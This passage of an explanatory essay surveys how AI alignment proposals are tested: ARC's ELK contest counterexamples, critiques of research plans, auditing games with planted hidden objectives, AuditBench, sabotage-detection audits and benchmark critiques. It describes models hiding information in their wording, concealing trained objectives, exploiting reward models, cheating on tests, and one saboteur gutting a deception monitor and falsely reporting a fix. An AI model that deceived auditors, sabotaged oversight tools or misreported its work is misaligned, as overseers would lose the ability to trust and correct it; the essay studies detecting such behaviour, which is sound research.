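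A dishonest reporter can get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a viewer would think there was a 10 percent chance that someone had faked the video, the reporter could say "stolen" in 10 percent of cases and use a meaningless detail of the internal state to choose which ones. Its answers would then vary a lot, but the variation would be unrelated to where the diamond is.

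The trainers could respond by rewarding only useful variation. They would have another AI guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guess is good. An AI with limited computing power should struggle to use random-looking answers.

But the reporter could hide a code in its wording. "Yes, it's there" and "Yes, the diamond is there" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can convey one bit of information. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million internal states. The reporter would help the other AI a lot while telling people only what they already believed.

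So the trainers allow only short, fixed answers and check that they are consistent with one another. That blocks simple codes, but the reporter can still make up some answers without contradicting the video or its other answers. ARC's extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The trainers could ban irrelevant questions. But if tampering is possible, the video also leaves open a lot about what is happening in the room, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

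Some of these counterexamples assume more than others. ARC thought that a reporter could essentially always vary its wording. The last code also requires that the reporter can efficiently store information in its choice of a made-up but believable world. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this kind of code could break and honourable mentions to those that varied wording was enough to break.

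### The 2022 contest

ARC ran the contest in January and February 2022. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples already on ARC's list, so that breaking it would require a new one. It didn't have to solve ELK. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports on an early batch of 30 proposals from 25 people, for which ARC paid eight people a total of $70,000. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

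Another family of proposals used continuity. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts, putting up the screen faster each time, and only on the tenth is it too fast for the camera to catch. The theft itself changes little between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator would give similar answers about both. A human simulator would say that the diamond was gone nine times, then suddenly that it was safe. This suggests that trainers could penalise sudden jumps in the answers. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored text but greatly changes its meaning, so a direct translator's answers would jump too.

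For most of the other main families, ARC could also describe a dishonest reporter that would do well in training:

| Proposed training method | How a dishonest reporter could still do well |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if another AI can use its workings to predict human behaviour | It simulates a person with code so scrambled that no other AI can reuse it |
| Penalise a reporter for reading too much of the predictor's internal state | Working out what a viewer believes sometimes takes less of that state than working out the truth |
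| Compress the internal state, so that a reporter can answer questions but can't tell what a viewer would see | The compression step simulates a person and keeps only that person's beliefs |
| Alter the internal state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers change sensibly | It detects the alteration and makes up answers to fit |
| Begin with a simple predictor and an honest reporter, and improve both in small steps | The predictor starts to use a completely new way of representing the world, and simulating a person is the easier way to cover it |
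| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human reasoning, so that honest descriptions save effort | It describes an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, and the model of human reasoning does the predictor's sums |

Many entrants suggested giving the human judges AI assistants. ARC had already allowed for this, because its human simulator imitates a person who has as much AI help as the training budget permits.

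ARC was impressed by the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches that ARC had also considered, at least at a high level, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. This might be because ARC had already covered most of the promising ideas, or because the entrants had all read the same report, with its list of failed strategies and its advice on where to look. We can't tell which from the contest, because nobody worked on the problem without ARC's description of it.

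ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal had little value.

One disagreement in the comments shows what such a mistake might look like. An entrant with an honourable mention thought ARC had rejected his proposal because a reporter could answer at random, and said that this objection didn't apply. ARC replied that it had actually put the proposal in the family that hidden codes could break. The entrant answered that his method would penalise such codes, since it tried to model the predictor's states accurately rather than make answers informative. ARC's respondent then admitted misremembering the proposal and perhaps misunderstanding it, and offered another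 counterexample to a new reading. The entrant wrote out a more precise version, and they were soon discussing which details were still missing. The new objection may have been right, but the original one seems to have applied to a different proposal.

### Where ELK stands now

After the contest, ARC's Mark Xu thought there was maybe a one in three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case. He said ARC was on track to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

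By 2026, ARC's work had changed a great deal. In an account of its agenda, an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Ordinary testing relies on the assumption that a model's behaviour on untested inputs resembles its behaviour on tested ones. ARC wants to make its estimates without this assumption, so that it could detect a rare catastrophic behaviour without having seen an example.

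For one simple kind of network, ARC has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than testing, on average across networks with random weights. Trained networks are far from random, so ARC has to find the structure that training created and use it to correct the estimate. It doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case.

Another part of the agenda, mechanistic anomaly detection, is closer to the vault problem. It aims to tell whether an output looks good for the right reasons, just as one would want to know whether the camera shows a diamond because there is one. The researcher says nobody has turned this aim into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. He reports neither a worst-case solution to ELK nor a proof that one is impossible.

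However, one of the contest's counterexamples still shapes ARC's research. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. ARC used this in 2022 against proposals to recognise a human simulator from its workings. In the worst case, such scrambling would also make it impossible to understand a finished model from its weights, so ARC now plans to watch the model during training and record each structure as it forms.

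### Plans that miss the hard part

A proposal can also survive every counterexample and still be of little use, because it solves an easy part of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this complaint about much of the field in "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. His standard is much looser than Christiano's in one respect, because he would accept a powerful AI that did one enormously useful task if the chance of it killing more than a billion people were below 50 percent.

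He doubted that existing methods could achieve even that. Developers have to train an AI in conditions where mistakes are survivable, and the training then has to keep working in dangerous conditions, where the first serious mistake may leave no chance to try again. He therefore asked how a proposal would help align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs (the chips used to train AI) in the world. He used this example to indicate roughly how powerful a system would need to be to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and didn't recommend actually doing it. In his view, many clever proposals fail this test because the system would be too weak for the task or too hard to align.

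Nate Soares, who co-wrote the corrigibility paper, applied a similar test to particular plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He asked whether each plan, if it succeeded on its own terms, would help with a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't. He had already argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything is harder than choosing where to aim it.

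He thought ELK wouldn't, for two reasons. First, the AI's new abilities might not come from the training process that the reporter was following. Humans became much more capable through culture and textbooks, with little change in their genes, and an AI might likewise learn a great deal between updates to its weights. Second, the AI's new concepts might quickly become unintelligible to the reporter. A reporter that did keep up would itself be a very capable AI, and someone would have to keep it honest through its own left turn.

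Soares gave similar verdicts on several other plans. He argued that training an AI to be truthful assumes developers can already aim it at a chosen concept, and that truth is a harder concept than diamond. But he didn't require a plan to be likely to work. He praised John Wentworth's research on whether different minds naturally form the same concepts because, although he expected it to fail, success would solve a big part of the problem he cared about.

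Christiano replied that the sharp left turn was too vague to count against ELK. He said ARC already considered specific ways a system might outgrow its training, such as making longer chains of logical deductions or learning by trial and error after release, and checked whether a proposed solution would still work. He wanted Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter stopped working. He also pointed out that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, so nobody has an example of a plan that fails only because of a sharp left turn.

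Wentworth objected that making the central difficulty concrete might be the hardest part of the research. Researchers who wait for a concrete failure before they worry may overlook patterns they can recognise but can't yet describe, as well as dangers they haven't imagined. Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal, but it needs examples. If several failures share a real pattern, someone should be able to show it in a particular case.

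Shah accepted that his own plans did little about a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and chose to work on the situations he expected. Richard Ngo, another researcher Soares had criticised, gave Soares's view about a 20 percent chance of being right. Others said Soares had misdescribed their work. The main author of the alignment section in the truthful AI paper said it had never claimed to offer a way round the central problems. Stuart Armstrong said that having an AI ask people about ambiguous data was a minor part of his method, though Soares had taken it to be a main one. Soares had warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans and had checked only a few of his imagined dialogues with the people in them.

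His essay is best read as a judgement about which subproblems matter. Someone who expects a sharp left turn has a good reason to prefer Wentworth's research to ELK, even if ELK is more likely to succeed. The essay gives little reason to drop ELK to someone who thinks a sharp left turn is unlikely.

A similar gap separates Christiano and Yudkowsky. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning. A year earlier, he had told Yudkowsky that he was more optimistic mostly because he thought it much more likely that people could muddle through until early AI systems had completely changed the situation, not because he hoped for new alignment techniques. A counterexample to an algorithm won't settle that disagreement, and commenters on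 *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still arguing about which of the two had made better predictions.

### What a counterexample settles

A counterexample is decisive when the proposal claims to work in every case, the counterexample is possible, and the proposal, as its author described it, fails there. For example, Harms's formula gave the destructive AI the higher score, so nobody needed to estimate how likely the ruined world was.

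The ELK counterexamples show only that a method isn't guaranteed to produce an honest reporter. Most of them assume that simulating a person is much easier than translating the predictor's information honestly, and ARC says such situations may or may not come up in practice. A developer who has to release a system next year and has nothing better could reasonably use the method anyway.

Combining several imperfect methods adds little safety if they share a weakness. If two methods each fail in 10 percent of the ways the world might be, both fail in only 1 percent when the failures are independent, but in 10 percent when one unfavourable fact breaks both. Many of the contest's proposals share a weakness of this kind, so using five of them could be little safer than using one. ARC sorted the proposals by counterexample, which makes shared weaknesses easier to see than a list of separate scores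 would.

If nobody finds a counterexample, how much that supports the proposal depends on how good the search was. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals are sound, and reviewers find the flaw in 80 percent of the others. They reject 72, and 10 of the remaining 28 are sound, so a surviving proposal has about a 36 percent chance of being sound. If the reviewers catch only 30 percent of the flawed proposals, 73 survive and the chance falls to about 14 percent. Nobody knows the real catch rate for alignment proposals, though Harms's readers missed the flaw in his formula.

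Vague proposals can also survive because there is nothing definite to attack. So in Christiano's procedure, researchers who can't break an algorithm make it more precise before giving it much credit. Even then, he expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments, years of failed attempts to break it, and experiments that might still reveal an unexpected failure.

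## Replacing judgement with benchmarks and planted test cases

Nobody knows what share of the flaws in alignment proposals reviewers miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, ask people who don't know how it was trained to investigate it, and count how many discover the behaviour. Whether an investigator named the planted behaviour is usually clearer than whether a method is good at exposing misaligned models. Somebody still has to judge how far the result applies to finding real flaws.

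### The first auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an "auditing game" involving reward models, which are separate AI systems that score answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases that a language model can learn to exploit. One group of researchers trained a language model to do whatever reward models would score highly, then trained it not to reveal this. Teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with behavioural tests, tools for examining its internal activity, and searches of its training data.

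*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

Even if the four teams had been equally well equipped, three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The training data was also unusually helpful. Marks acknowledged later that year, in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, that the data included documents that more or less stated what was wrong with the model. An auditor who found one immediately understood most of the problem, and a model that became misaligned by accident probably wouldn't come with such documents. But the test was realistic in one way,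 because the model's objective led to some bad behaviour that nobody had directly trained.

Games like this take a lot of work to set up. Marks estimates that building the model took the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person, though he thought he could build another in 1.5 to 3 months. Each team can also play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

### Auditors that can play again

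An AI agent can start the same game from scratch as many times as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that won the original game 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. In one investigation, tools for reading the model's internal activity led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

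A second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88 percent of runs, it produced a test that could distinguish a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. A third agent searches for anything worrying by holding hundreds of conversations at once. Anthropic reports that this agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic also warns that the 42 percent may be unrepresentative because the first agent was developed on the same game used to test it.

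AuditBench addresses the shortage of test cases with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on. They planted each one in two ways, by training a model on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or, for a stronger effect, by also penalising confessions.

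An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if another AI judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
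| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

These averages combine very different results for different test models. The agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time, averaged across tools, on models trained with documents and the weaker method of concealment. On those trained with example conversations and the stronger method, it succeeded 22.2 percent of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

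Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer either. One tool let the agent have the model continue plain text, but the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool picked up internal activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It means researchers can't assume a tool will help an audit just because its output contains the answer.

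### Looking for saboteurs

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help build new ones, so a model trying to sabotage the company would have plenty of opportunities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's checks before release would catch such a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two without that training. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception, one saboteur emptied the program's list of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the fault.

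An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to identify which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each of the others.

On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The two subtler saboteurs scored about the same on average as the innocent models, which often misbehaved erratically. The person succeeded by reading the worst transcripts.

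Leike's optimism about 2025 rests largely on overall scores from automated audits, but here such scores missed two models that sometimes said outright that they meant to do harm. However, all five models scored worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the saboteurs would have stood out if the innocent models had behaved as well as it did. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't train the saboteurs to hide, and they expect a model that made its sabotage look like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

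### Should alignment have a number to raise?

Marks thinks that scores like these could change how people do alignment research. He argues that researchers in other parts of machine learning know what they are trying to improve. For example, someone designing a reinforcement learning algorithm wants it to get more reward in standard environments. Alignment researchers often can't say what would count as progress. As a result, newcomers don't know what to work on, people argue about which approaches are working instead of measuring it, and a few senior researchers end up setting the field's direction.

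Marks therefore proposes that auditing researchers build tools that make auditing agents more successful on a standard set of tests. For instance, someone studying how two versions of a model differ would try to help an agent discover that one had become misaligned. He admits that the tests aren't good enough for this yet. When he wrote, open-ended auditing had only one high-quality test model.

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in the comments. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Before Darwin, nobody could have listed the problems in biology that evolution would solve, and if physicists after Galileo had settled on a metric to improve, they would have missed most of the later progress. In Ngo's view, junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing. They should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does,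 rather than optimise somebody else's proxy, which is bound to be poor.

Marks replied that he agreed about bad metrics. He was defending one metric that he had reached after a lot of technical work, not metrics in general, and he wanted Ngo to explain what was wrong with it. He also thinks solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. The physicists of 1945 convinced people that they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion than earlier physicists would have thought possible. If great discoveries can't be specified in advance, that counts against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a score.

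Ngo's examples from history are good reasons not to make every alignment researcher try to improve the same number, but they don't show that this number is a bad one for auditing, whose purpose is to find faults. AuditBench does partly support his worry. On the easiest group of models trained with documents, tools for reading or altering internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger concealment training, those tools made the agent slightly worse than with chat alone. With a benchmark containing only the easy models, researchers would have chosen the wrong tools for the hard ones. They needed a broader benchmark to discover this, which supports Marks's position.

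Fabien Roger, another commenter, thought most of the difficulty and value lay in building good test models. He expected a given method to work on a given model either almost always or almost never, so an improvement from 50 to 60 percent would matter little. Some AuditBench results look like this. In one set of 16 attempts, plain chat exposed a model's bias against AI regulation once, and two of the tools that used a second AI exposed it 15 times. Someone choosing tools for an audit would learn more from results for each kind of model than from the overall average.

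The dispute is becoming more urgent because AI agents can now work on improving alignment scores. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real misalignment.

### Safety scores that track something else

A benchmark can also give reliable scores for the wrong property. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model was. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the weights chosen to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of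 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and zero would mean no tendency for one to rise with the other.

Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capability. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was 62.1 percent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so MT-Bench was more closely correlated with general capability than two capability tests typically were with each other. A company could therefore report a higher "alignment" score by training a larger model, without making any separate progress on safety.

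A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still measure something about safety. Understanding an instruction to stop helps a model obey it, so more capable models might be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should improve on what would happen anyway as models become more capable, and that improvement is hard to see in a score that rises with capability. They also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

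Later that year Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a different problem with benchmarks that use an AI as the judge. When they changed an important fact in each of a model's answers to one popular benchmark, the score fell by 13 percent. When they made all the answers sarcastic instead, it fell by 96 percent. A developer who trusted this judge would learn to prioritise fixing tone over correcting factual errors.

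Feuer and colleagues built an alternative from 19 existing tests with known answers. They reasoned in part that a model can't be truthful without knowledge of the facts, so they counted better performance on world knowledge as greater honesty. But Ren and colleagues use world knowledge as one measure of capability. The new benchmark removes the judge's bias toward style, but its honesty score risks bringing back the problem Ren and colleagues had identified, by partly measuring capability.

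The models in both studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but newer work also criticises averages. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts in which goals conflict, people legitimately disagree, or important information is missing. For example, a user who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability might be a security expert or an attacker, so a good answer might begin by asking about authorisation. Only 13.7 percent of the responses from four models recognised the difficulty and handled it well. This result shows that a response can look cautious or helpful and still omit a question the model should have asked, but it doesn't show how common such failures are, because Bao and colleagues chose the prompts and defined a good response.

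### A method that did well on its own terms

A clear recent example of a misleading proxy comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will be a concept people can recognise. They train the autoencoder to rebuild the original numbers accurately from as few features as possible, and for years they got better at this. But nobody knows a model's true features, so better scores didn't show that researchers were getting closer to finding them.

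In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Their data included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as a request to put harmful-looking text into capital letters. Some of the jailbreaks in the final test hadn't appeared in training.

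The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. On the new tricks, it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9 percent of the time. No single feature from the autoencoder could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even on the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks, where the team had expected features to have an advantage. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

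The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoder, which had helped the team notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before training the probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned to rely partly on question marks. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports that simple methods can find such faults in a dataset about as well as autoencoders can.

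Smith and colleagues didn't think their result alone was enough to change course, but together with several negative results from other groups, it persuaded them to set aside basic research on sparse autoencoders for now. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues later tested the method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on artificial data in which they had planted the true features, and it recovered 9 percent of them.

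Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that sparse autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts people already know and still be very good at finding ones they don't. An audit is a fair test of this, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoder features raised the agent's success at finding one model's bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, but other tools did better. Across all the models, the features helped little.

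Much as Ngo would have predicted, the field spent years improving a number that turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. But the researchers discovered the mistake by measuring how well the method detected harmful requests. That task is worth doing whether or not anyone cares about features, so the method couldn't succeed at it merely by improving the field's usual number. An auditing agent's success rate has the same advantage, as long as the planted behaviours resemble the ones people need to find.

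### Tests as grounds for stopping a release

A bad test result can also be a reason not to release a finished model. The auditor who identified the three saboteur models for Treutlein and colleagues wrote that he would try hard to block the models' broad release.

A result like this is easier to act on than one showing no bad behaviour. If a model sabotages work in a fair test, the developer knows that it can, even if the tests left out many other situations. If it behaves well throughout, it may still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover. So a set of tests can be good enough to justify stopping a release but not good enough to justify going ahead.

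### When a planted case resembles a real one

Finding planted faults is better evidence that a method would find real ones when the model hides them as well as a dangerous model would. Greenblatt thinks current tests are weakest here. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so talking to them and watching what they do works well. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. A capable model might also notice that it is being audited and behave until the audit ends. Anthropic's test with the three saboteurs didn't cover either danger.

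Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity. They can't say which of their training methods produces faults most like those that emerge from ordinary training, so a tool that works across all the methods deserves more trust than one that works only where the faults are easiest to find.

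The auditors should also know no more than they would in a real audit. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* points out that most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, and that checking it is fairly easy. A researcher who knows the planted behaviour can therefore accidentally reveal it while adjusting an agent's instructions. The auditors' access should also match a real audit. The teams that won the original game had training data, so their success is weak evidence that an outside auditor who can only chat with the model would succeed.

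It also helps to include some harmless models. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, and their auditor found enough odd behaviour in them to leave some suspicion.

Marks suggests testing auditors on faults that nobody planted but that were discovered after a model's release. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered its users. Auditors who didn't know about these faults could examine the same models to see whether they found them. This would be a more realistic test than any planted case, though it would leave out faults that users haven't noticed.

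## Commissioned expert review and how far reviewers agree

Planted faults are a good test of methods for finding faults. A funder deciding whether to support a mathematical theory of reasoning has no comparable test, so it usually asks experts to read the work and judge it. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which recommended grants to the foundation Good Ventures, ran an unusually thorough expert review of MIRI, the nonprofit behind logical induction and the corrigibility paper. Open Philanthropy and MIRI published much of the evidence, including predictions that MIRI made before it saw any reviews.

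### What the reviewers read

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate. MIRI wasn't part of mainstream academia, its research didn't always fit an academic subfield, and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Its main agenda, Agent Foundations, aimed to describe good reasoning and decision-making precisely enough for people to understand what an advanced AI system was doing. Open Philanthropy asked for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and reviewed five:

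- The proof-checking paper is about programs that rewrite themselves. Such a program might want to prove that its new version is safe before installing it, but Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any power can't prove its own consistency, which limits how far the program can trust a successor that reasons as it does. MIRI's software proves theorems that get round this for any fixed number of successors, at the price of a stronger mathematical assumption for each extra one.
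- The coherence paper gives a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims while respecting the logical connections between them.
- The delay paper is about a forecaster that learns the right answers only after longer and longer delays, as it would if it were predicting the results of ever longer computations.
- The predictors draft was an unfinished paper on approximation algorithms.
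- Logical induction was a new result that MIRI hadn't yet written up.

Open Philanthropy asked for results by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its own advisers. The work reviewed was therefore not simply MIRI's best.

Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It got two outside reviews of each paper except the proof-checking paper, for which it could find only one suitable reviewer. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference. Logical induction had no outside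 reviewers because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it after hearing a presentation.

The outside reviewers judged the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and how much the results improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited time. They didn't have to say whether the work would make AI safer, which was a question for the advisers and for Dewey, who spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety. When the reviews were in, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to discuss them.

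### Two verdicts and a grant

The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought it could help but would be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

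The reviewers judged the progress in most of the work to be "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The proof-checking paper was an exception, and the predictors draft got very mixed reviews. The advisers thought the results as a whole were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They expected a supervised student to do substantially better.

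Some of MIRI's supporters thought this comparison was unfair because it seemed to measure how difficult the theorems were, when the purpose of the research was to find the right concepts. One reviewer replied that the reviews had addressed the concepts too. For example, an outside reviewer of the coherence paper had asked why its conditions were the right ones. One condition concerns infinite sequences of sentences in which each implies the next, and the reviewer saw no reason why anyone making a decision should care about them. This is an objection to the success criterion, and it doesn't depend on how hard the theorem was to prove.

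Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal. The verdict on the research would hardly have justified even that amount on its own, but Open Philanthropy also gave weight to its uncertainty about the verdict, MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem, the value of unusual approaches, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. The size of the grant is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewers thought of the research.

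Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood it better. But people who find a subject promising are also more likely to keep thinking about it, and the review's evidence was consistent with both explanations.

### Unimpressed for different reasons

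Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that reviewers who reached the same verdict sometimes disagreed about basic facts. Both outside reviewers of the delay paper thought its result was minor. One estimated that an expert could reproduce it in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

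They also disagreed about earlier research. The reviewer who gave the longer estimate listed nine works on learning from delayed answers and said that at least two already allowed unlimited delays. The other believed the paper had no earlier work to build on, because nobody had considered unlimited delays before. Anyone could settle this by reading the nine works, but a funder who saw only the two low scores wouldn't know the reviewers disagreed about it.

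A numerical score would leave out the doubts that two readers of the coherence paper had about their own judgments. One, an outside reviewer, had looked at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". They advised taking this reaction with a huge grain of salt because they hadn't read carefully. The other, an adviser, doubted the paper's value for safety but thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result.

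The reviewers of the proof-checking paper, by contrast, agreed that the work was good but disagreed about whether the subproblem mattered. The outside reviewer called it an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they didn't expect future AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems. The other adviser had similar doubts but found it about as promising as other proposals in the field.

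### What MIRI predicted

Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy's lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, asked MIRI to predict the reviewers' verdicts. He thought the predictions might help him interpret the verdicts. Soares (2016) published the predictions he had made as MIRI's executive director, and his replies to the reviewers, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Soares warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

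| Work | Good | Middling | Bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence paper | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| Delay paper | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers thought it a minor result |
| Predictors draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Opinions were very mixed, counting the advisers' |
| Proof-checking paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |

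He was broadly right about the coherence and delay papers and wrong about the proof-checking paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. But one reviewer of the delay paper found several problems in its proofs and concluded that the results could not be established as written, though considerable effort would probably repair them. Soares admitted that the proof was a bit lax, and one of the paper's authors then published clarifications defending the disputed steps.

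Soares accepted many of the other criticisms and agreed with nearly all of the harsher review of the delay paper. He thought neither that paper nor the coherence paper was particularly compelling alone. MIRI was interested in how they fitted together. One contained a method that respects logical connections, and the other a method that learns from patterns. The simplest ways of doing each turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Soares had counted the two papers as one result when he listed MIRI's top five. If he was right, reviewing them separately left out the main finding.

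His list also included a game theory paper that he gave at least a 40 percent chance of a good outside verdict. Open Philanthropy didn't review it.

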